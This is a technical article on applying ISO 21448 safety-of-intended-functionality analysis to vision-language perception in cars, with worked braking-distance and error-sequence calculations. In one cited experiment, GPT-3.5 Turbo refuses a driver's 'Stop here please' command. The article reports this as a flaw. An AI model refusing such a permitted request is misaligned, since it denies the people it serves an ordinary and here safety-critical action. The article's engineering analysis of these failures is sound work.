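# Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) analysis for vision-language perception

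## What SOTIF analysis is, and where vision-language models enter it

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the branch of road-vehicle safety concerned with vehicles that become dangerous while working as designed. Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking is driving along an unlit road at night. An oncoming car's headlights flood the middle of the camera image, and a pedestrian steps into the road within the glare. The camera has no fault and the detection software runs as written, but the pedestrian has almost no contrast against the glare, so the detector reports only the oncoming car and the brakes stay off.

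This case is invented, but *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (2026) starts from the same problem: an automated vehicle may miss a pedestrian or another vehicle even when its perception system operates as specified.

ISO 26262, the long-standing series of standards for electronic failures in vehicles from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is of little use here because it concerns malfunctions, and the glare case involves none. Under ISO 26262, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises it, engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, people's exposure to it and how well someone could control it. From these ratings they derive an integrity level, which sets how rigorous the development work has to be.

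*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers what ISO 26262 leaves out. It replaced a 2019 specification, ISO/PAS 21448, and extended the scope to all levels of driving automation. ISO explains the division by noting that the older ISO 26262 series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". It concedes that the detector's blindness could be called a systematic fault, or design error, but treats it separately because the remedies differ. Engineers remove a fault by restoring the intended behaviour, whereas the glare case requires changing either that behaviour or the conditions under which the car may drive itself.

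### From insufficiency to harm

ISO (2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, which are either insufficiencies of specification or performance insufficiencies. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a condition on the road triggers it. In one of ISO's examples, the system cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation, such as a sensor's limited range, that contributes to hazardous behaviour in the same way.

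The glare case could be a performance insufficiency, a specification insufficiency or, quite often, both. It is a performance insufficiency if the requirements call for detecting pedestrians against oncoming headlights and the detector cannot do it, and a specification insufficiency if nobody thought of oncoming headlights when writing the requirements.

An insufficiency has an effect only when a triggering condition, a specific condition of a scenario, sets off the system's reaction. In this example, the triggering condition is glare in the part of the image where a person is walking. The component then produces an output insufficiency, in this case an object list with the pedestrian missing. If the planning software acts on that list and the car keeps its speed, the result is hazardous behaviour, which ISO defines at the level of the whole vehicle. The hazard is the potential source of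 harm that this behaviour creates, namely a car that does not brake for someone in its path.

A hazard leads to harm, meaning injury, only if the scenario also contains conditions in which the hazard can hurt somebody and nobody gains control in time. If the driver looks up and brakes in time, the hazard does not lead to harm.

In ISO's own example of a triggering condition, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. This is close to inventing an object, whereas in the glare case the system misses an object that is present. Many papers on vision-language models call both errors hallucinations, which is unfortunate because they lead the car to behave in different ways.

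In this model, a component's error does not necessarily lead to a hazard. If the car also has a radar that detects the pedestrian, the camera's weakness causes harm only in combination with a weakness elsewhere, and ISO calls it a multiple-point functional insufficiency. If the camera's weakness leads directly to hazardous behaviour, it is a single-point one. Triggering conditions also depend on the system. Oncoming headlights are a triggering condition for a detector that glare can blind, but not for one that can handle glare. Engineers therefore cannot assume that a list of triggering conditions compiled for one kind of perception component applies to another.

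ISO also includes reasonably foreseeable misuse by people in the chain, and classifies it as direct or indirect according to its effect. A driver who switches on a highway function in a town, where it then fails to respond to a stop sign, commits direct misuse, which is a potential triggering condition. A driver who falls asleep while supervising commits indirect misuse, which doesn't trigger anything but leaves the driver unable to intervene.

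Older papers use slightly different terms. The 2021 draft for comment of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* uses "performance limitation" where the published standard uses "performance insufficiency". The draft also defines an insufficiency of specification as leading to hazardous behaviour. The published standard uses the weaker "contributing to", which fits better because several small insufficiencies often combine.

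### Known and unknown scenarios

SOTIF analysts sort driving scenarios into four areas, based on whether a scenario makes the system behave hazardously and whether the analysts know about that scenario.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

If someone on the development team has considered headlight glare and found that the detector fails, the scenario is in area 2 and the team can address it. Otherwise, it is in area 3 and may go undiscovered until a customer encounters it. SOTIF work aims to shrink both areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers shrink area 2 by changing the system or restricting its use, and area 3 by discovering the scenarios in it.

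The areas classify scenarios relative to one particular system, so replacing the detector means reclassifying them. A scenario that the old detector was shown to handle becomes untested again with the new one.

The clauses of ISO 21448 that carry the work run in this order:

- Clause 5: developers specify the function, its architecture and its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions of road, weather, traffic and speed for which they design it.
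- Clause 6: analysts identify hazards, evaluate their risk and set acceptance criteria, the stated levels below which residual risk counts as reasonable. (Residual risk is whatever remains after all safety measures.)
- Clause 7: they look for potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and judge whether the system's response is acceptable.
- Clause 8: where it is not, developers modify the system, restrict it, hand control to the driver or guard against misuse, and then revise the description from Clause 5.
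- Clause 9: the team plans verification and validation.
- Clause 10: testers evaluate known scenarios, separately for sensing, planning and actuation and then for the integrated system.
- Clause 11: they evaluate the residual risk from unknown scenarios.
- Clause 12: reviewers weigh the evidence and recommend for or against release.
- Clause 13: the manufacturer watches the vehicles in use and resolves what turns up.

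In practice the sequence repeats, because every change made under Clause 8 alters the system described under Clause 5. In Clause 7, a weakness is a "potential" insufficiency until someone has established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour.

### Vision-language models and their relatives

A conventional object detector learns a fixed list of classes from labelled images and returns boxes, each with a class and a score. A vision-language model (VLM), trained on broad data rather than for one task, takes images and text and answers in text. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes VLMs as language models with visual input added, which allows tasks such as captioning an image or answering questions about it.

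Inside a typical VLM, an image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting layer converts these lists into the form in which the language model handles words. The language model then receives the converted image together with the prompt, the text in which the user states the task. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), the software selects one, often by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, and the process repeats with the new token added. The probability of a whole answer is thus a product of one factor per token:

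P(answer | image, prompt) = P(t₁ | image, prompt) × P(t₂ | image, prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | image, prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

A vision-language model generates each token based on the image, the prompt and the tokens before it. Rewording the question can therefore change what the model reports about the same image, and an early mistake can cause others later in the answer. If tokens are selected randomly, two runs with the same image and prompt may also disagree. A conventional detector has no prompt and, once trained, normally gives the same bounding boxes for the same image.

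An experiment by Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, shows how much of a VLM's task the prompt can define. They asked three VLMs to list the road users and traffic lights in street images. The prompt named the relevant object types and added eight rules, including one to leave out pedestrians on sidewalks and one to return only a comma-separated list. A model that follows these rules omits a pedestrian on the kerb who is about to step into the road. The human annotators followed the same rules, so the reference answer omits the pedestrian too, and the omission doesn't count as an error. That may be a sensible choice for a benchmark, but in a vehicle's prompt the sidewalk rule would be a potential insufficiency of specification.

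Researchers also count CLIP-type models as vision-language models, though these do not generate text. They encode an image and a phrase separately and return a score for how well the two match.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs driving or robot actions, often with a written explanation. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) studies Alpamayo R1, a driving VLA from NVIDIA with ten billion parameters. At each step, the model produces a path of 64 waypoints and a sentence such as "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead."

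### Four roles in and around the vehicle

How much a SOTIF analysis has to prove about a vision-language model (VLM) depends on where engineers use it. In the role furthest from the car, an engineer may use a VLM offline to label recorded images, search for rare scenes or help with a safety analysis. Yu and colleagues point to several projects that generate safety arguments with language models. Although the model never runs in the car, its mistakes can still affect the car. A pedestrian missing from the labels can leave a gap in the training data or make a failed test count as a pass. For this role, the natural question is how far engineers can trust the VLM as a tool. ISO 26262 sets requirements for confidence in software tools, but ISO's specification for AI in vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), gives no specific guidelines for tools that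 themselves use AI.

A VLM can also serve as a runtime monitor, a separate check that flags inputs or outputs that should not be trusted. *Vision and Language* (2026) reports a test of CLIP-type matching as a fast hazard screen. Prompts for particular categories of hazard raised fewer false alarms than one broad "hazard" prompt, and the screen worked best when the hazard changed the whole scene, as poor visibility does. These results are more encouraging for detecting fog than for detecting one pedestrian in a patch of glare. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues tried a slower variant in which one VLM checks whether another's answers are consistent. They measured an average response time of six seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers about 83 metres, and they warn that the checking model can also hallucinate.

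A VLM fits the hazard model most directly when it serves as a perception component in the driving loop. Its answer replaces or supplements the detector's output, and the planner acts on it. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* addresses this role by benchmarking ten large models against two specialised detectors on images chosen for SOTIF-type difficulties. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues also address it in their main experiment, which used 1,000 daytime front-camera images from Boston and counted an answer as correct only if it listed every relevant object in the right number. Their best model, GPT-4.5-preview, answered correctly for 28.7% of the images. Over the whole set, it missed 1,591 objects and reported 252 that were not there.

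Those figures come from three models well behind the current ones, and the scoring treats missing one distant car the same as missing a cyclist ahead. Still, all three models missed more objects than they falsely reported, and they did so in daylight without adverse weather, conditions that exclude the glare case.

In the last role, perception merges with planning. A VLA such as Alpamayo R1 goes from camera images to a path and need not produce an object list in between. This fits poorly with ISO 21448, which assumes a system that senses, plans and acts, and has testers verify each of the three separately. When a VLA produces a bad path, the analyst cannot readily tell whether the model missed a pedestrian or detected the pedestrian and misjudged the situation. The model's written explanation cannot reliably replace the object list, because it is not guaranteed to report what determined the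 path. *Vision and Language* describes an intermediate design that feeds a VLM's internal summary of the scene into a separate planner. It concludes that a planner needs explicit information on where other road users are and how they move, not just more information.

Merging the stages also creates a new source of hazards. SimLingo, a research VLA that drives in the CARLA simulator, accepts instructions from its user, and Yu and colleagues analyse what happens when the user asks for something dangerous, such as reversing without checking what is behind. They use the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 and list the inability to reject such an instruction as a malfunction. Under the definitions above, it fits SOTIF better because the model follows the instruction as trained, no component fails, and the instruction may count as reasonably foreseeable direct misuse.

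### What the standards cover

ISO 21448 formally covers AI perception. Table 1 of the 2022 edition lists causes of hazardous events and the standards that address them, and it assigns "Functional insufficiencies of artificial intelligence-based algorithms" to ISO 21448 itself. The corresponding table in the 2021 draft has no entry for AI, although the draft's introduction already mentioned machine learning. The standard's scope covers cases where safety depends on situational awareness from complex sensors and processing algorithms, with no exception for any type of model. A VLM that helps a production car perceive the road meets that condition.

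Two papers from 2026 nevertheless argue that the standards do not cover these models. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues write that driving features built on VLMs or language models "fall outside the scope" of ISO/PAS 21448 and ISO 26262. But the reason they give is "limited concrete guidance" on verification and validation, which concerns the standards' content rather than their scope. They also rely on old sources, naming the 2019 specification that the 2022 edition replaced and citing a 2018 analysis of ISO 26262 for the lack of guidance.

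Priyadershi and Frtunikj's work is harder to dismiss because it uses the 2022 edition. They call VLA planners "not yet covered by automotive safety standards" and use ISO 21448 only as the closest frame of reference. They measured how much image noise Alpamayo R1 tolerates in each type of driving situation, and how often its path deviates severely once noise has changed its explanation. They include the noise limit in the ODD (Clause 5.2) and also use it as a triggering condition (Clause 7.3). They use the share of severe deviations as the severity entry (Clause 6.4) and combine the two numbers into an acceptance criterion (Clause 6.5). Together, these results support a release argument (Clause 12).

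This exercise did not fail at any step, which suggests that VLAs fall within the standard. But the paper had to supply its own criteria. It counts noise as tolerable while the path error stays within 15% of its value on clean images, a figure it describes as "reasonable but arbitrary". Because there were no collision data, it uses the size of a deviation as a proxy for the severity of an accident. It leaves open how large the share of severe deviations may be. ISO 21448 requires the analyst to answer each of these questions but does not explain how to do so for a model of this kind.

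The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that current driving benchmarks measure safety and comfort but miss risks specific to VLAs, such as faulty reasoning, errors in following instructions and text output that contradicts the visual input.

ISO/PAS 8800 adds some detail. ISO presents it as an extension of both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 that is not restricted to particular AI methods. It applies whether the AI performs the function itself or acts as a safety mechanism, so it covers both the perception component and the runtime monitor. It contains a method for deriving safety requirements for AI systems and a framework for arguing that they are safe. But it concentrates on established kinds of machine learning and does not go into any specific method, including deep neural networks. According to the introduction, AI has so many applications and changes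 so fast that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements". *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, works through the specification for a machine-learning object detector, which is rather different from a VLM that takes a prompt and answers in free text.

The two papers are right about the practical difficulty but wrong, or at least imprecise, about its cause. Even though no clause mentions VLMs, a manufacturer cannot argue that SOTIF does not apply to its VLM. It has to meet the same objectives as the maker of any other perception system, but with less guidance on how to do so.

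Both documents are under revision. According to DIN's *Road vehicles* (2025), the German standards institute's project page, work on a second edition of ISO 21448 began on 14 October 2025. The project entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026) lists a working draft study that opened on 3 July 2026, with the committee draft and public enquiry still to come. The scope in that entry repeats the 2022 text and mentions no new class of model. The 2022 edition is therefore still the one to use.

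ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. In March it abandoned a plan for a new version in two parts, one of which was *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026), and replaced it with a new series of full international standards. On 7 October 2026 ISO registered the projects for *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), on general requirements. Part 2 of the new series is to be independent of technology and application, and it leaves refinements for specific AI methods to later parts. If ISO produces guidance specific to VLMs, it would most naturally appear in one of those later parts.

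## Specifying what the component must perceive

A SOTIF analyst judges whether an output is insufficient by comparing it with a written specification of what the component should report. For a conventional detector, the developers write much of this specification when they choose the classes and label the training images. If the classes are cars, cyclists and pedestrians, the detector makes an error when it misses a pedestrian, but it misses a mattress because the list has no class for one.

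Nobody chose a list of objects that a general-purpose VLM must recognize. The model may well name a mattress, a fallen ladder or a loose horse, and this open vocabulary is much of its appeal, because it could cover objects that the engineers forgot. But nobody guaranteed that it would. If its answer omits a mattress in the lane, no design document defines whether that is a failure of its intended function, so the carmaker has to decide.

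Free-text answers must be interpreted before anyone can count errors. "Car", "vehicle" and "a stopped hatchback" may all refer to the same object, and "the road looks mostly clear" neither reports an object nor rules one out. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues matched their models' answers to the reference labels using a list of synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words. In a car, such a list would become part of the perception chain, and a missing word could cause the system to miss an object that the model had reported correctly.

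The prompt is also part of the specification. A VLM receives it as input, in ordinary words, and its output depends on how it interprets them, whereas a detector's requirements document only guides the engineers who build the detector. This makes it harder to distinguish an insufficiency of specification from a performance insufficiency. Given a prompt containing the phrase "relevant obstacles", for example, the model may interpret the phrase in a way that is defensible but still wrong for the car. As a rough test, engineers can reword the prompt. If a clearer version reliably removes the error, the specification was at fault.

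### Deriving requirements under ISO/PAS 8800

Clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800 describes how developers turn safety requirements on the vehicle into requirements on an AI component. Hazard and risk analysis is done earlier, at the vehicle level, under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The developers receive the safety requirements allocated to the AI system and a description of its inputs, functions and interfaces. They refine these into requirements specific enough to build and test against. If the component cannot meet a requirement, or meets it for only part of its input space, the developers tell the vehicle-level team.

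Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the process for a stop-sign detector and describes its input space in two ways. The semantic description, which Hawkins takes from the ODD, covers the roads, weather and signs the detector must handle. The syntactic description covers the form of the data, such as image size and resolution. Both start rough, and the developers add detail as they learn which features of the environment affect the output.

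The requirements start with the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers divide this by the number of signs the car is likely to meet in that distance to get the allowed probability of missing any one sign. Because the camera records each sign in many frames, they can convert this probability into a rate per frame. The car's speed and worst-case braking determine how early it must detect the sign. Hawkins derives a requirement of correct detection in 95% of frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres, with a position error of at most 1.2 metres.

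The requirement on false detections is less clear. Where there is no sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that more than 99% of such frames must have no stop sign detection, or that the detector must never report an absent sign with more than 99% confidence. These readings describe very different detectors, so even a single sentence written by an expert about a narrow task can contain an insufficiency of specification.

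Hawkins then translates these requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that accounts for missed signs, false detections and box placement. The detector must reach this score across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. These levels give 1,728 combinations, and the development data must represent every viable one. The score is poorly suited to a VLM that answers in text, because calculating it requires boxes ranked by confidence. Token probabilities can't readily replace those confidence values, since the model splits probability between words such as "car" and "vehicle" even when it has recognised the object.

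Developers often cannot compute an error probability because the input space is too complex. *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, a vendor's webinar (Mickle and Nelson, 2025), gives an example that starts with the requirement that the probability of missing a nearby pedestrian twice in a row stays below one in a million per hour. The developers replace this with a measurable requirement, that no such double miss occurs over a set number of driving hours, and a qualitative one, that they demonstrate sufficient diversity among the pedestrians.

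Numbers derived in this way must also be consistent with one another. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) derive requirements for a module that checks whether a car is inside the ODD for hands-off driving. The module must be at least 99% accurate, make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If each score comes with a classification, the module makes at least 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 of those to be wrong. The two error limits are compatible, but the accuracy requirement adds almost nothing to the ten-hour limit unless a long run of errors counts as one. The example is only a proof of concept, but it includes a useful correction step, in which testers compare the measured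 risk with the vehicle-level target and tighten the thresholds if the risk is too high.

For a VLM, the derivation has gaps at both the vehicle level and the training level. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already broken the vehicle's risk criterion down into error rates for the AI component. It says this has not been done for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself until it asks a person to take over. At the training level, Hawkins passes requirements down to the training data, trains many candidate detectors and selects the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. A carmaker that buys a finished VLM cannot do this for the original training. The detailed guidance in Clause 9.5 also concerns supervised learning, in which developers supply the correct answers, whereas a VLM acquires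 much of its ability by predicting text from broad data.

### Specifying a report of stationary obstacles

Suppose a carmaker wants a VLM to report stationary obstacles in the car's lane. The ODD is dry urban roads in daylight, at speeds up to 15 m/s (54 km/h). The numbers below are illustrative, but any real specification would need values for the same quantities.

The required range depends on the delay. The car needs a detection distance of

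d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t the time from taking the image to the start of braking, and a the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers before it brakes and the second is the braking distance. At 15 m/s and a deceleration of 4 m/s², braking takes about 28 metres. A delay of 0.5 seconds adds 7.5 metres, for a total of about 36. A delay of 3 seconds adds 45 metres, for a total of about 73.

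Latency alone can therefore make a correct answer insufficient. If the VLM correctly reports an obstacle 50 metres away but the car starts braking only after 3 seconds, 5 metres remain, and the car hits the obstacle at about 49 km/h. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, it would have stopped 14 metres short of the obstacle. On a slippery road that limits deceleration to 2 m/s², the car needs about 64 metres to stop with the 0.5-second delay and 101 metres with the 3-second delay.

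These figures are optimistic because they assume that the model receives an image at the moment the obstacle comes into range. If the model processes one image at a time, it may have just started on the previous one, which adds a delay of up to another t. This raises the required range to about 43 metres for the fast model and 118 for the slow one. Allowing 5 metres for an overestimated distance and 2 metres of clearance once the car stops gives 50 and 125 metres. The slow model also has few chances to correct a miss. A 95% detection rate per frame is adequate for a stop-sign detector that processes dozens of frames of each sign, but a VLM that produces an output every 3 seconds may get only one usable frame.

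For the fast model, the specification could read as follows.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Classes | Any object in the lane that the car cannot safely drive over, including people and stopped vehicles |
| Range | 50 m |
| Position | Distance overestimated by at most 5 m; sideways error at most 0.5 m |
| Output format | One fixed record: nearest obstacle with distance and sideways offset, or "clear", or "cannot tell" |
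| Time limit | 0.5 s from image to start of braking; a late answer counts as "cannot tell" |
| Abstention | "Cannot tell" whenever the images do not support an answer out to 50 m |

The class requirement keeps the open vocabulary but is hard to test. Without a size limit and many borderline examples, testers will disagree about whether cardboard boxes and plastic bags count. The word "stationary" is also a problem, because a single image usually cannot show whether the car ahead is waiting or moving. The carmaker has to give the VLM several images, take the speed from another sensor, or drop the word and have the VLM report everything in the lane.

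The sideways tolerance is tighter than the 1.2 metres that Hawkins allows for signs. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, an error of 1.2 metres could place an obstacle outside the lane when the obstacle is in the path of a car 1.9 metres wide. Phrases such as "slightly to the left" are too imprecise for this tolerance.

The format limits the answer to one obstacle because a VLM generates its answer token by token. If an entry takes 20 tokens and each token takes 20 milliseconds, every additional obstacle adds 0.4 seconds, so the model would be slowest in crowded scenes. The format also needs an explicit "clear". Mahawatta Dona and colleagues asked for an empty output when there was nothing to report, but a planner cannot distinguish an empty output from a failure to answer. They also count a model's refusal to process an image as a type of hallucination, and in a car a refusal should count as "cannot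 tell".

Abstention is useful only if the car can act on it. If another sensor shows that the view is clear for 30 metres, the same calculation gives a safe speed of about 10 m/s, and the car can slow to that speed. The specification must also limit unnecessary abstentions, since a model that always answers "cannot tell" would never miss an obstacle.

Current VLMs are poor at judging when to abstain. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested this with pairs of questions that differed only in the evidence supplied. One version had enough camera views and time steps to support the answer, while the other lacked something essential, so the correct response was to abstain. Without training on the task, the best model answered 67.31% of the questions correctly when it had enough evidence, but it answered correctly,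 abstained when it should and located all the evidence in only 21.55% of the pairs. The images were undegraded, so the test covers missing views and missing history but provides little evidence about glare or fog.

### Assuring a model that somebody else trained

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of assuring a general-purpose model into upstream and downstream parts. Upstream, an AI company chooses the data and trains the model for many purposes. Downstream, a carmaker installs the model in a particular vehicle for a particular task and must show that the result is safe. The carmaker does not control the training data or training decisions, and has little access to the model's technical details. If the model is hosted, the supplier also controls when and how it changes.

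This breaks the usual chain of evidence in automotive machine learning, which runs from data collection to final testing. The carmaker can write a prompt, test the model, switch to another model or add checks, but it cannot trace an unexpected omission to a gap in the training data. If the VLM runs on a remote server, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the vehicle's interactions with the model but not the model's development, although a developer may use the document as a reference where no domain-specific guidance exists.

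To show what can go wrong, Feakins and colleagues ran Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which speech-recognition software transcribes a driver's spoken command and a language model selects a script for the vehicle to execute. They spoke 30 commands to each of four models, ten each for highway, intersection and parking scenarios.

| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Agreement with keyword rules |
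|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.83 s | 4.62 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.09 s | 4.55 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.65 s | 5.24 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.50 s (language model only) | 105.07 s | 19 of 30 |

The longest delay matters most for safety. At 15 m/s, a car covers almost 1.6 kilometres in 105 seconds. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model and the fastest on average, refused to assist when told "Stop here please". The other three models selected the stop command. The refusal illustrates the upstream problem, since training a chatbot to decline some requests can also make it decline a request to stop a car.

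The last column measures agreement with simple keyword rules rather than correctness. For "Please speed up", the rules selected a lane change to the left, and all four models did the same.

The experiment tested voice commands rather than perception. Its delays include an average of about 1.2 to 1.6 seconds for speech recognition. A camera-based VLM would not need that step, but it would have to process images. Feakins and colleagues designed the experiment to show that such failures exist, not how often they occur, and 30 commands per model would be too few to estimate a rate. Their conclusion that reasoning models are "entirely unsuitable" for automotive use goes further than this evidence, which comes largely from one preview model in one configuration. The distance calculation supports the narrower conclusion that a carmaker needs an upper limit on the delay and a defined response when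 the model exceeds it, however short the average delay is.

### What an in-house model would solve

Rather than put a hosted chatbot in the braking path, a carmaker would probably fine-tune a smaller model for the task, freeze it and run it on the car's own computer. This removes several of the problems. The supplier can no longer change the model without notice, and the network can no longer delay an answer. With fixed hardware, a fixed image size and a cap on answer length, engineers can also set a realistic limit on the delay, although they still have to meet it. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) describes efficient deployment of such models on automotive hardware as ongoing research.

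Fine-tuning also helps with the specification, because labelled examples can define an obstacle more precisely than a prompt. Nguyen and colleagues used 13,215 pairs of questions to fine-tune Gemma-4-12B, a model small enough to train on a single graphics card. The model's success rate on the combined measure of answering, abstaining and locating evidence nearly tripled, to 63.29%.

That is a large improvement, but the model still failed on more than a third of the pairs, in a test built the same way as its training data. The training also reduced images to at most 384 pixels on the longer side. With a camera that covers 70 degrees, an obstacle 60 centimetres wide at 50 metres would span about three pixels. The improvement in when the model answers therefore doesn't show that such a model could find the obstacle.

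Even if a carmaker owns its model, the model keeps whatever it learned from data that the carmaker did not choose and may be unable to inspect, unless the carmaker trained it from scratch. Fine-tuning can also change a model in unintended ways. Feakins and colleagues cite earlier work in which this happened after training on seemingly harmless data, such as mathematical symbols. A carmaker that fine-tunes a VLM to recognise obstacles therefore has to retest behaviour that it did not mean to change.

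A carmaker that trained a model from scratch would no longer depend on an upstream supplier, but it would spend much more and probably lose some of the broad knowledge that made a VLM attractive. It would still have to define what counts as an obstacle, set the tolerances and decide when the model should abstain. Freezing the model prevents retraining from changing its behaviour, but vehicles, road layouts and objects on the road continue to change. After each update to the weights or the prompt, the carmaker would have to check again whether the component meets its requirements.

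## How a perception error becomes a hazard

An analyst can use a specification to tell when a perception output is wrong. Whether the error is dangerous depends mostly on how long it lasts and how the rest of the car responds to it.

The car in the earlier example, which must report obstacles in its lane, needs about 36 metres to stop from 15 m/s. If a stopped van comes into range at 50 metres, the car has about 14 metres to spare. At ten images a second, each image in which the detector misses the van uses up 1.5 metres of that margin. The car still stops about 13 metres short of the van after one miss, but hits it at about 8 km/h after ten in a row.

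These limits depend on the whole car, not just the detector. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 4, it can still avoid a collision after 18 misses in a row. If a VLM replaces the detector and produces only two outputs a second, the car travels 7.5 metres with each miss, and two misses in a row cause a collision under normal braking.

### Error sequences and patterns

ISO 21448 explains how a wrong output leads to hazardous behaviour, but it provides no way to describe how errors follow one another over time. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) adds one to the standard's model. Its SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM) uses error sequences, which record when a component's output is wrong. A hazardous error pattern is a rule that identifies which of a component's error sequences are dangerous, such as "at least 19 missed frames out of 150". A hazardous behaviour pattern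 is the equivalent rule for the vehicle, such as "at least two seconds without braking during the approach".

Testers have to measure how often such a pattern occurs, because they can't calculate it from the error rate per frame alone. Successive frames show almost the same scene, so glare that hides a van in one frame will probably hide it in the next. If a detector misses 5% of frames, treating the misses as independent gives a probability of about one in ten trillion for ten in a row, which is too low when the same glare affects them all.

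STEAM also separates the conditions that affect the sensors from those that affect whether hazardous behaviour ends in harm. In this scheme, the colour of a stopped car affects only the camera image, road friction affects only the outcome of a failure to brake, and an obstacle in the lane affects both. Because the vehicle-level analysis needs only the conditions that affect the outcome, engineers can reuse it when they replace a conventional detector with a VLM.

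### Working backwards from the crash

Czarnecki and Kuwajima call their method Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors (MoSAFE). It starts with the behaviour of the vehicle and works back towards the sensors. In their main example, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches a stopped vehicle 117.5 metres ahead and should stop 5 metres short of it. The planner keeps recalculating the deceleration it needs,

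a = v² / (2(d − 5))

where v is the car's current speed and d its distance from the stopped vehicle in metres. It brakes once a reaches 1 m/s² and can go up to 8 m/s².

The analysts then interrupt the braking. During an interruption, the car accelerates at 1 m/s² unless it is already at its set speed. The shortest total interruption that can cause contact is 1.97 seconds, and a total longer than 3.57 seconds can cause an impact in the highest severity class. Two interruptions totalling 4 seconds led to an impact at 6 m/s, but a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment causes an impact at the same speed. Since one continuous interruption at the worst moment is always at least as bad as several shorter ones with the same total, the analysts need to calculate only that case.

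The approach lasts at most 15 seconds, or 150 steps of 0.1 seconds. If braking stops in fewer than 19 of those steps, the car can't crash for this reason. The analysts next look for the weakest precondition, which is the broadest set of inputs that would make the planner stop braking in 19 steps or more. This set is easy to find in the simplified model because the planner stops braking in exactly those steps in which it receives no report of the stopped vehicle.

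The planner gets that report from a tracker, which links detections over time and keeps reporting an object through a short run of misses. The tracker can keep misses from reaching the planner but never adds any, so a crash requires at least 19 missed detections. This limit is conservative because some sequences with 19 or more misses are harmless.

The backward reasoning works for the planner and the tracker, whose code engineers can read, but it stops at the detector because they can't work out every image that would make a neural network miss a car. They instead test the detector under different conditions, measure how often the hazardous error pattern occurs and compare the result with a limit from the acceptance criterion. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that this can be enough, even if engineers don't identify the triggering conditions as Clause 7 of ISO 21448 requires. This would make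 a VLM easier to analyse, but the measured rate only holds for conditions that the test data cover.

The method was tested on a complete automated driving system in a simulator. Configured for that system, the model guaranteed safety for up to 7 missed frames if the tracker had not yet picked up the stopped vehicle, and up to 16 if it had. In the simulations, 23 consecutive misses at the worst moment caused no collisions in 100 runs, while 24 caused collisions in 17% of runs and 27 caused one in every run. The model was stricter mainly because it assumed the car would accelerate as hard as it could during the missed frames.

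An error that lasts throughout the approach can be less dangerous than a few seconds of misses. When the analysts made the car brake 14% less than necessary all the way, it overshot its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres. Even with half the necessary braking, the overshoot stayed under 2 metres, because the planner kept recalculating and braked harder towards the end. The planner can correct a moderate error in distance or speed this way, but only if perception reports the object.

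### Errors that a vision-language model adds

A VLM can make the same errors as a conventional detector, along with several that come from generating text.

| Error | Example | Likely effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The answer omits a pedestrian in the lane | No braking |
| Invented object | The answer reports a stopped car on an empty road | Hard braking, with a risk of being hit from behind |
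| Wrong state | The answer gives a red light as green | The car enters the junction |
| Late answer | A correct report arrives after the car should have braked | The same as a run of missed objects |
| Refusal | The model declines to process the image | Depends on the fallback |
| Contradiction | The explanation announces a move to the right and the path goes left | Anyone who relies on the explanation expects the wrong manoeuvre |

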